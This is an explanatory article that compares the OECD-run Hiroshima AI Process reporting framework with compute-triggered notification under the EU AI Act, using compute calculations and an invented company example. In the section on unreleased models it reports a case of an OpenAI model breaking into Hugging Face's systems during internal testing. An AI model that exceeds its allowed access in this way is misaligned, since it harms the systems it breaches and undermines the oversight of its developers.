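# Voluntary reporting under the G7 Hiroshima AI Process compared with compute-triggered notification

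## Two ways of finding out what AI developers are doing

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is an initiative on advanced artificial intelligence that the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies began in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. Its central text is a voluntary Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has run a Reporting Framework for the Code. Organisations voluntarily answer a questionnaire about how they manage the risks of their AI, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

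Several legislatures have taken a different route, requiring a developer to notify or report to a government when the computation used to train a model passes a set amount, called a compute threshold. This duty is compute-triggered notification. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires a company to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks, like those behind chatbots) that it trains with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

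Developers know far more about their models and safeguards than governments or the public do, and both arrangements address this gap. A company that trains a large model knows what data went into it, how many chips ran and for how long, which dangerous abilities its testers looked for and what they found. Outsiders know what the company chooses to publish and what they can learn by using the product. Even specialists who advise governments have limited access to this information. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* to advise the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, on the AI Act's threshold. They drew much of their advice from limited data and informal talks with employees of AI companies. Of the several companies that had recently released models specialising in reasoning, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared details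 of its training methods or of how it allocated its computation.

Notification is mainly a tool for learning that a powerful model exists or will soon exist. Each notification concerns one model, and the developer must send it to a public authority. A Hiroshima report is broader and looser. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes its purpose as giving a "bird's-eye view" of how an institution develops and deploys AI. Any eligible organisation may file one, whatever the size of its models, and the report need not single out any model.

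### Training compute and how to calculate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. Speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

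For most language models, two figures are enough for a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training text). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Running the model forward to make a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four. Some models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the network. For those, N counts only the parameters that are active at a time.

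Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta disclosed both figures. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is old by now, and its compute total doesn't show how dangerous it is. The total is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and well under half of 10^26, the figure in a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force. A developer with such a model would have a duty under a rule that used the lower figure but not under one that used the higher. Most models are far below both. The European Commission's guidelines, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, include the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The same formula gives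 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for that model, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

The formula leaves out some operations, notably the extra ones needed to process long texts. Erben and colleagues compared its result with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, which came to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6 per cent. A regulator can also estimate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the training time and the share of peak speed that the chips reached. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of close to 10^15 operations a second. Language-model training usually reaches between 20 and 60 per cent of peak speed. At 40 per cent, a cluster of that size would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

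### Why compute became the trigger

Researchers have made a detailed case for using compute as the trigger, though legislators may have had different reasons. Heim and Koessler begin with scaling laws, the regular relationship found in experiments between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Better prediction tends to come with greater capability. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and its failures also do more harm because more people rely on it.

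That argument makes compute a rough proxy for risk, and Heim and Koessler concede that direct tests of what a model can do are a better guide. But no one can test a model before it exists or count its users before its release. Developers can estimate compute earlier, because they choose N and D before training starts. A company about to use thousands of chips for two months has already planned and paid for the run, and can calculate whether the total will pass 10^25. Legislators who want to hear about a model before its release therefore have few other measures to choose from.

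Heim and Koessler also argue that training compute is inexpensive to calculate, and that a cloud company renting out the chips could in principle confirm the total without seeing the developer's secrets. Since compute costs money, a high threshold leaves small firms alone. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold as an initial filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely with better methods, not to determine what safeguards a model needs.

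The weak point in this case is the definition of "training". Developers now do much to improve a model after the main training run, by fine-tuning it on selected examples or rewarding good answers, and they also train it on text that other models wrote. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the compute total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. Erben and colleagues would count whatever directly changes the final model's parameters, and would generally leave out the generation of synthetic data. The choice matters little for Llama 3.1 405B, because a fifth more compute would still leave it between 10^25 and 10^26. For a model close to a threshold, the definition could determine whether its developer has to notify anyone.

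Erben and colleagues also report that the link between compute and capability has weakened. Some recent models owe part of their ability to extra computation when answering, which training totals don't include, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability. They still regard training compute as the best measure available before release. Their evidence reasonably supports using it as an early warning, but offers much less support for using it as a measure of danger.

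### From the Hiroshima summit to version 2.0

The G7's process began without any plan for company reports. In their communiqué of 20 May 2023, the G7 leaders observed that the governance of new digital technologies had not necessarily kept pace with the technologies. They told the relevant ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and to hold discussions by the end of the year. The suggested topics included copyright, transparency and disinformation. The leaders also accepted that policy instruments might vary between G7 members, which left room for the EU to legislate while others relied on guidance.

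On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders welcomed two documents, a set of guiding principles and the longer Code of Conduct, and called on developers to commit to the Code. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains 11 actions. In shortened form, developers should:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with internal and independent external testing;
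2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them;
3. publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do, and on suitable and unsuitable uses;
4. share information and report incidents, working with industry, governments, civil society and academia;
5. adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks;
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders;
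7. use watermarks or similar methods, where feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated content;
8. give priority to research that reduces societal, safety and security risks;
9. give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. help to develop and adopt international technical standards;
11. manage the quality of their data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

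The G7's actions cover a very wide range of issues. Action 1 covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves, as well as bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. Action 9 is more about doing good with AI than preventing harm.

Actions 3 and 4 come closest to notification but still differ from it considerably. Under them, developers should publish a transparency report for "all new significant releases", so the information comes out with the product, and each developer decides which releases are significant. Developers should also share information with public authorities "as appropriate". The G7 set no compute threshold or deadline and named no office that developers must notify about a new model. It described the whole text as "voluntary guidance".

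The G7 promised in the Code to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations followed it. Ministers took this up in the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency. In its third annex, *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, they undertook to find tools for monitoring organisations that commit to the Code "on a voluntary basis", so this monitoring would cover only volunteers. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it in the summer of 2024. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries took part before the pilot closed on 6 September. They included developers of advanced AI, global technology companies, universities and firms that audit AI.

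The Reporting Framework opened on 7 February 2025, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group. At the launch, the OECD (2025) promised "comparable information" on how companies assess risks, report incidents and share what they know. Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) simplified the questions, with small and medium-sized firms particularly in mind, and sorted them by role, so that a company that builds models sees different questions from one that only uses them.

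Over those three years the process widened to include more kinds of organisations and more countries. The Code addressed organisations "developing the most advanced AI systems", but by 2026 the OECD was also trying to attract small businesses that deploy other people's models. Separately from the questionnaire, Japan launched a Friends Group in May 2024 for countries beyond the G7 that support the process. Legislators, by contrast, use a compute threshold to single out a few very large models and leave everyone else alone. Some of the contrast between the two designs comes from this difference in aim, rather than from whether reporting is compulsory.

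### In what sense an alternative

The OECD does not offer its framework as a substitute for law. Its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* comes closest to stating a position when it reports that participants at a meeting the OECD co-hosted in New Delhi in February 2026 discussed how voluntary frameworks "can complement national policies". The G7 likewise called on organisations to follow the Code's 11 actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", so the Code is meant to provide guidance until firmer rules arrive, and perhaps afterwards.

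Others emphasise what the framework can do where no such rules exist. The World Economic Forum (2025) values it as a way for organisations to demonstrate accountability "even in the absence of binding regulation". CAIDP, a member of a community of organisations that support the process, welcomed the first company reports in 2025 as a meaningful step. But it also told the G7 that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity that human rights need, and urged its leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law.

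The Hiroshima framework is an alternative to compute-triggered notification in a limited, practical sense, as a working example of voluntary reporting without a compute trigger. A company can file a Hiroshima report and also notify the European Commission, and doing one does not excuse it from the other. But many governments have no compute threshold in their laws, and some may be considering whether they need one. For these governments, the Hiroshima reports are evidence of what developers will disclose voluntarily.

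## How a Hiroshima report is made and published

KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, has reported under the Hiroshima framework twice. The OECD lists the first report, which used version 1 of the questionnaire, as published on 18 April 2025, and the second, which used version 2.0, as published on 2 October 2026. KDDI is a useful example because it has described how it wrote its answers.

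### Preparing the answers

An organisation may report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or has one of two looser ties to the OECD's work on AI. KDDI, for example, qualifies because it is based in Japan, which is a member. Registration on the version 1 site had four steps, labelled account, organisation, activity and summary. The person who opened the account gave their name, job title and work email address, which the OECD collected to authenticate the answers.

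Most of the work then takes place inside the organisation. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) set out the usual steps in *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook (Version 1.0)*, with help from companies that had already reported. A coordinator gathers existing policies and public documents, finds out which departments can fill the gaps, circulates drafts and gets management's approval. Microsoft's staff said they had started from the company's existing governance framework and its published transparency report. KDDI gave the questions to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds. Employees then checked the drafts, and executives approved the report before KDDI submitted it.

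KDDI liked this method partly because it kept confidential material out of the drafts. But a draft written from public sources contains little that a patient outsider could not already have found. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* also says that organisations should leave out confidential or proprietary data. They may circulate a Word copy of the questionnaire internally but must submit their answers through an online form, which the OECD expects to take a few hours.

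Each organisation also decides whether its report covers a particular model, a service or the policies of the whole organisation, according to Ema and colleagues, who advise stating the choice at the start. This freedom makes reports harder to compare. One company may describe how it tested a single language model, while another answers the same question with a policy that covers hundreds of products.

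### The version 1 questionnaire

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* (version 1) has 39 questions in seven sections. Version 2.0 has 31 numbered questions in the same sections.

| Section | Questions in version 1 | Questions in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 6 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 8 |
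| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 6 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 5 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance mechanisms | 2 | 2 |
| 6. Research and investment to advance AI safety and mitigate societal risks | 4 | 2 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 39 | 31 |

The questions in version 1 are either open-ended or yes/no with room for an explanation. In the Word copy, only the question on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks has an explicit yes/no box. Many others, such as "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?", would allow a one-word answer. That example is the last of five parts of a single question on information security. Other questions, such as "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?", need some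 thought.

The OECD set no page limit. Bogen and colleagues counted 10 pages in the report from the Japanese AI company ABEJA, 18 in Hitachi's and 23 in Amazon's. Some of that length may be repetition, since Ema and colleagues found that several questions in different sections overlapped. Sharing information about incidents, for instance, comes up in section 1 and twice more in section 4.

In version 1, the OECD does not ask how much compute an organisation has used to train a model. It also does not ask for the names or number of models, or when training began. The question in Section 3 about "new significant releases" covers only how the organisation's public documentation reflects them.

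The OECD also doesn't ask for test results, although it asks a good deal about testing. Reporting organizations describe how they carry out tests such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also state whether they use risk metrics, how they share the outcome of evaluations, and which kinds of results they publish. A company could fully answer the last question by writing that it publishes the results of its safety evaluations and red-teaming, without giving any results.

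Companies may volunteer all of this, and a report about a single model will presumably name it. But a government could not rely on even a complete and truthful version 1 report to find out whether a company had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The omission is consistent with the Code of Conduct, which has no compute threshold either.

### What changed in version 2.0

In version 1, companies that build language models had to answer the same questions as companies that offer services based on them. Ema and colleagues recommended either separate templates or a division between common and optional sections. Microsoft's contributors to their handbook suggested a modular form for model developers, application developers and deployers. The OECD adopted the same three roles in version 2.0. At the launch, the OECD (2026) reported that it had refined this version in a pilot with organisations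 from seven countries.

A respondent now starts by ticking one or more roles. Model developers design, build and train models. Application developers turn models into products or services, and deployers put those applications to use. Symbols beside each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for.

The separation between roles is quite limited, at least in the Word copy of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. Everyone uses the same form, and 22 of its 31 questions carry the deployer's symbol, so a small firm that only uses other companies' AI still has more than two-thirds of the questionnaire to consider. Only the question about sources of training data is for model developers alone. Model developers have every question except the one about telling users that they are dealing with AI, which the OECD directs to the other two roles.

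#### Tick-boxes and small firms

For most reporters, the larger change is probably the answer format. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for prospective participants, explains that version 1 used free text, while version 2.0 combines fixed choices with text. For example, when asked how it finds vulnerabilities and misuse, an organisation can tick internal red teaming, independent third-party red teaming, public benchmarks, incident reports and many other practices, then explain its answers in text boxes.

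When the framework launched in 2025, Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) described the answers as standardised and comparable. But the answers were free text, so anyone who wanted to know how many companies used outside testers had to read every report and decide what each company meant. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* points out that readers of version 2.0 reports can count the organisations that tick a practice and also read how each one applies it. Readers still need the text to interpret the counts, because a company that hired outside testers once can tick the same box as one that hires them for every release.

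Several options make the form easier for small firms. They can tick "not applicable" on many questions, leave irrelevant stages of an AI system's life blank, and say that they have delegated security tasks by contract to a model or infrastructure provider. They can also state their size, from fewer than 10 employees to 250 or more. The form is not obviously shorter, though, because its 31 numbered questions contain more than 40 lettered parts, some of which apply only after certain answers. Version 2.0 is simpler mainly because respondents can choose from a list before having to write anything.

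Most questions also have a "Tools used / Metrics used" field, which connects the report to the OECD.AI Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, an online directory. Reporters can name tools they already use or propose new ones for the catalogue. For a metric, they need to give only its name, not any model's score.

#### Questions dropped, shortened and added

The OECD merged or cut questions mostly in the sections on governance, research and public benefit. It replaced two version 1 questions about the UN Sustainable Development Goals with one about projects with "societal or public benefits". It also moved the questions about sharing incident information into section 1, where respondents now indicate in a table which groups have access to their reporting mechanisms. How testing informs action on risks is no longer a separate question.

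Some of the wording is also milder. In version 1, the question about safety research covered bias, disinformation and fairness. Version 2.0 replaces these with "data quality and representativeness" and "information integrity", though fairness remains in a question about data collection.

Two additions matter more for frontier companies. In the first, an organisation explains how it decides that a severe risk would be "unreasonable" unless it took adequate steps against it. An organisation without formal thresholds can describe its decision process instead. In the second, it explains how it decides to deploy a system, including who has the authority, what evidence they need, who must sign off and what safeguards must be in place. Organisations also report whether any national AI safety or security institute takes part in their testing.

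Another new set of questions covers agentic AI, which the OECD defines for this purpose as systems that can plan, act or use tools autonomously. Organisations that build or deploy these systems tick the kinds of control they apply, such as limits on which tools an agent may use, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring, and logs of what the agent did. They can also tick "Not currently implemented", which is useful because it lets them admit a gap plainly. Further boxes cover risks from several agents interacting and ways to interrupt an agent during a task. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, counted 26 organisations that build or deploy agents among the first 31 to report under version 2.0.

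The OECD took other additions from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are a separate set for AI organisations. These additions include a question about publishing anonymised statistics on how people use AI and a box on testing models in under-represented languages. Section 3 also ends with an optional request for an estimate of the staff time and money that compliance takes.

The OECD still does not ask for training compute, model names or test results. Its note to the new question about unreasonable risk gives two kinds of threshold as examples, one based on what a model can do and the other on how severe the harm could be, but none based on compute. The OECD mentions "computational efficiency" elsewhere, as an example of environmental research. A reporting company can tick a box to say that it publishes summaries of test results, and the OECD then asks for links. Readers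 may find the results through those links if the company has published them.

This limits how useful the questionnaire is to a regulator, even where it covers the same subjects as a law. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA found that 80 per cent of the questions touched on requirements in the EU regime, and that 58 per cent of those, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire, aligned strongly or partially. A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can therefore reuse much of it in a Hiroshima report. Using a Hiroshima report to meet EU requirements is harder, because the report need not include the compute total on which the duty to notify under EU law depends.

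### The attestation and the Secretariat's checks

The version 1 questionnaire ends with a box where the organisation confirms that, to the best of its knowledge, its information is "accurate and truthful at the time of submission". This attestation covers only what the organisation knew on that day, and the box has no space for a responsible executive's name or signature. The Word copy of version 2.0 has no such box, but the online form may still have one, since the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the attestation among the requirements for a submission.

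The same page sets out what the OECD Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, does with a report. Staff check that:

- the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction;
- it has answered every question;
- its supporting materials, such as links, are accessible.

The Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". If a company writes that outside experts test every model before release and adds a working link to its testing policy, its report passes all three checks whether or not the tests took place. A company that does no outside testing can also pass if it says so. Ema and colleagues advise organisations to write "Not yet implemented" in such cases and never to leave an answer blank.

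The OECD reserves the right to request supporting information that it will not publish, and further submissions between yearly reports. It does not explain on the page what would prompt these requests. Since it has also ruled out assessing the substance of the answers, the requests give little reason to trust any particular answer.

The OECD seems to have carried these rules over unchanged from its version 1 site, which used the same wording, so the page's heading about the pilot of version 2.0 doesn't necessarily mean they are provisional.

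In a later disclaimer on the page that lists the reports, the OECD goes further and states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the content of submissions before publication. The disclaimer for version 1 had no such sentence and only made organisations responsible for the accuracy of their information. Organisations are now "solely responsible" for the content, and by submitting they confirm that they have the necessary internal approvals. They also accept responsibility for anything they disclose by accident.

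The two statements are compatible if "content" means the substance of the answers, because someone can test a link without judging the claim it supports. A more literal reading of the disclaimer leaves some doubt about whether staff still carry out even the three formal checks before a report is published. Under either reading, the fact that the OECD published a report is not evidence that the report is true.

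### Publication, the HAIP Brand and the yearly update

The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it. Visitors can browse the collection by keyword, country and reporting period. Organisations can submit at any time, but publication may take months. All 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026 have a publication date of 2 October, so if the dates are right, any company that filed in June waited at least three months. The OECD published four later reports in November, on three different days.

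Organisations that publish a report are also listed under the HAIP Brand, which the OECD grants to those that commit to the Code of Conduct and complete the questionnaire. The listing shows their names and logos alongside their reports. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains the brand's emblem, which has a cherry blossom for Japan's G7 presidency in 2023, an olive tree for Italy's in 2024, and roots in the form of a neural network.

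The OECD states that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices or AI systems nor certifies that it complies with the Code, though the emblem could easily be mistaken for a quality mark. Organisations do not promise to carry out the Code's 11 actions in either version of the questionnaire. They describe their practices, and can stay on the list after reporting that they lack some of the practices the questionnaire covers. The emblem therefore shows that an organisation has filed a report, which readers must judge for themselves.

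Under the FAQ, an organisation must complete the questionnaire again at least every 12 months, and the OECD may delist one that does not. At the launch of version 2.0, however, the OECD only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually. KDDI's two publication dates are more than 17 months apart, although part of that gap may be due to the OECD's delay in publishing. The OECD's other dates are cut-offs for its own analyses. The next analysis will use reports received by 15 January 2027, but organisations can still file after that date.

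Yearly reports are most useful if readers can see what has changed. In November 2025, Ema and colleagues complained that readers could no longer see the older version once an organisation updated its report, and proposed that the OECD keep a version history. By the end of November 2026, the OECD's list had separate entries for KDDI's 2025 and 2026 reports, so the problem seems partly solved, but it may remain for updates within a year. The telecommunications company NTT submitted an update in September 2025, but the list has only one NTT entry for that year, dated 11 April.

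## How a compute threshold triggers a duty to notify

KDDI could choose whether and when to file its Hiroshima reports. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that expects to train a large enough model must tell the European Commission within two weeks or risk a fine. Article 51 defines general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission of them. The duty falls on the "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider can be a company outside the EU.

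The two articles are short, and most of the practical detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so developers have good reason to follow them.

### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

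A developer first needs to know whether its model is a general-purpose one. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model above that figure can still fall outside the category if its abilities are narrow. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech. A system that only plays chess would also fall outside, however much compute its training took.

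Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if the cumulative compute used to train it is greater than 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer shows otherwise. A developer can apply this test before training. It only has to calculate the compute, not judge whether the model is dangerous, before it notifies the Commission.

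The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a fixed proxy for the most advanced capabilities, which keep rising. The Commission accepts that what counts as "most advanced" will change each year, and it can adjust the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Until it does, a growing number of models will probably pass the threshold while being far behind the frontier.

### Counting the compute

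Researchers disagree about whether to count some computation, such as that used for fine-tuning and synthetic data. For this threshold, the European Commission says developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It lists exceptions, which it may revise.

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training (the main training run), fine-tuning and any other computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Tests and red-teaming that do not improve the model |
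| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new model or uses as its starting point | Training a "parent" model whose behaviour the new model learns to imitate, a method called distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
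| | Exploratory research, and failed experiments with synthetic data |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The exception for distillation is probably the most important. A developer can use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and then train a much smaller one to imitate it. The smaller model may have much of the larger one's ability, but the 10^26 FLOP does not count towards the smaller model's total. The developer would have to notify separately for the larger model if it meant to put that model on the EU market.

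Larkfield, an invented company used here to illustrate the count, plans to train a language model with 150 billion parameters, all active for every token, on 9 trillion tokens of text. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic. To produce them, an older Larkfield model with 200 billion parameters will write 4 trillion tokens, and Larkfield will keep the best quarter and publish none of it. Generating text takes only the forward pass, which uses about two operations per parameter for each token. Larkfield has also set aside 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by being rewarded for good answers.

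Pre-training: 6 × (150 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) = 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Synthetic data: 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Later training: 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Total: 10.9 × 10^24, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Larkfield is over the threshold only because the Commission's definition is broad. Pre-training alone would leave it at 8.1 × 10^24. Adding the later training and the synthetic tokens it kept, but not the 3 trillion it discarded, would bring the total to only 9.7 × 10^24. The total excludes the compute used to train the older model.

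Developers may use any method of estimation, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. For Larkfield's estimate, that allows a true total from about 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This wide margin makes the threshold less exact, since a developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 might use 1.1 × 10^25 and would have no duty to notify until its monitoring revealed the error. Developers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty in their estimates. They cannot reduce the total by training with less precise numbers, because every operation counts equally whatever its precision.

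### The two-week deadline

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the law as amended to July 2026, a developer must notify the Commission "without delay" and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second phrase moves the deadline to before training in most cases. The Act's preamble assumes that developers can tell beforehand whether they will pass the threshold, so the Commission expects them to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin. If it is below, they should track their actual and expected compute use in case the total rises.

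Suppose Larkfield completes its estimate on 1 February 2027 and starts pre-training on 15 February with 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip averages 40 per cent of its peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, the 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training takes about 59 days and ends around 15 April. If Larkfield then spreads its later training evenly over four weeks, the cumulative total passes 10^25 FLOP on about 22 April.

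Larkfield knew on 1 February that it would pass the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 February, the day pre-training starts and about four months before a release in mid-June. Under a rule based only on the compute already used, the notice would be due by 6 May, about 80 days later.

The notice can be brief. The Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the developer arrived at it. Larkfield would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and explain its three calculations, including any approximations. It would not have to describe its safeguards or include test results, which it could not have at that stage. Developers send notifications to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, through a separate submission procedure that also handles longer documents such as safety frameworks and reports of serious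 incidents.

#### One model, many releases

A new product name does not necessarily require a new notification. In its FAQ, the European Commission treats all versions derived from the same large pre-training run as one model. If Larkfield released an improved version in September after more reinforcement learning, the Commission would treat it as a later stage of the model it already knew about. The Commission chose this reading because it found no good way to decide which changes are big enough to make a new model. It concedes that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is legally a new model.

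This reading also lengthens the transition period. Developers have had to notify the Commission since 2 August 2025, and those already training or planning a model above the threshold on that date had two weeks to do so. But developers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. The Commission acknowledges that a product launched in 2026 could still benefit from that delay if it derives from an older pre-training run.

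Companies that modify somebody else's model usually have no duty to notify. They become the provider of the modified model only if they change it significantly, which the European Commission indicatively defines as using more than a third of the original training compute. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original compute of a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of the threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers of open-source models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, according to its *General FAQ*.

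#### Models that stay inside the company

The Act covers models that reach the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. In an article on unreleased models, *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, Zhang Ying (2026) argues that this exclusion is a structural gap. One of Zhang's examples is an OpenAI model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing in the summer of 2026. OpenAI did not intend to release the model. Zhang argues that whether the Act's safety duties apply to such a model is open to interpretation.

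The gap is narrower for notification than Zhang's argument might suggest. A developer that plans to release its model has to notify the European Commission before the model is finished, so a company in Larkfield's position cannot wait until launch. The Commission also considers that internal use puts a model on the market if the model is essential to a product or service for customers in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. A model that a company uses only for its own research and never means to sell is a harder case. The Commission might receive no notice of it, even if it is the company's most capable model.

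### Contesting the presumption

A developer can argue in its notification that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk category despite passing the threshold, but the developer bears the burden of proof. The European Commission wants evidence about what the model can do or is likely to do, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and strongly advises developers to add details of the model's architecture, data and training methods. A developer that contests the classification therefore has to reveal much more than one that accepts it.

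The argument most likely to succeed is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Larkfield's compute total is only just over the threshold, and the Commission considers how far a model exceeds it. If leading models in early 2027 are far more capable than Larkfield expects its own to be, it has a reasonable case. It could submit forecasts in February and test results in May, because the Commission may consider information that arrives after the notification.

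The Commission holds that safeguards reduce a risk the model still presents, so a developer cannot avoid the systemic-risk category by promising to refuse dangerous requests or restrict access. It can, however, use these measures to meet its duty to reduce systemic risk.

Contesting does not suspend the developer's obligations. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the developer a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. If the Commission accepts them, the model leaves the category when the developer learns of the decision. If Larkfield learned of that decision on 1 June, it would still have had to meet the extra obligations from 22 April, when the model passed the threshold, until then. It would also have to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision changed substantially, for instance if further training made the model much more capable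 than Larkfield had forecast.

### Designation and the missing list

The European Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk category when its compute is below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the data, benchmark results, and the number of business and other users. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A small distilled model that runs as a capable agent could therefore come under the rules despite its low compute total.

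The Commission does not expect developers to notify it of models below the threshold unless it has designated them, so it has to find candidates for designation in some other way. Once it designates a model, the developer takes on the extra obligations when it learns of the decision, and must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold whose developer failed to notify it. In that case the obligations date back to when the model met the condition for notification, so the developer gains no legal advantage by failing to notify.

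The Commission has had these powers since August 2025 but has been slow to set up the system for using them. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had given low priority to further rules on the designation criteria in an internal document. The Commission began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and the scientific panel had met for the first time only shortly before, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

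Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no deadline. The Commission appears not to have published the list by October 2026, more than a year after the duty to notify took effect. It did not mention a list when it announced the start of enforcement, and its page on Article 52 had no link to one that month.

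The AI Office must still have some idea of which models belong on the list. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The authorities therefore know more than they did before the Act, but the public cannot look up which developers have notified the Commission. Under the Hiroshima framework, anyone can see which developers have reported and read their full reports.

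### The United States

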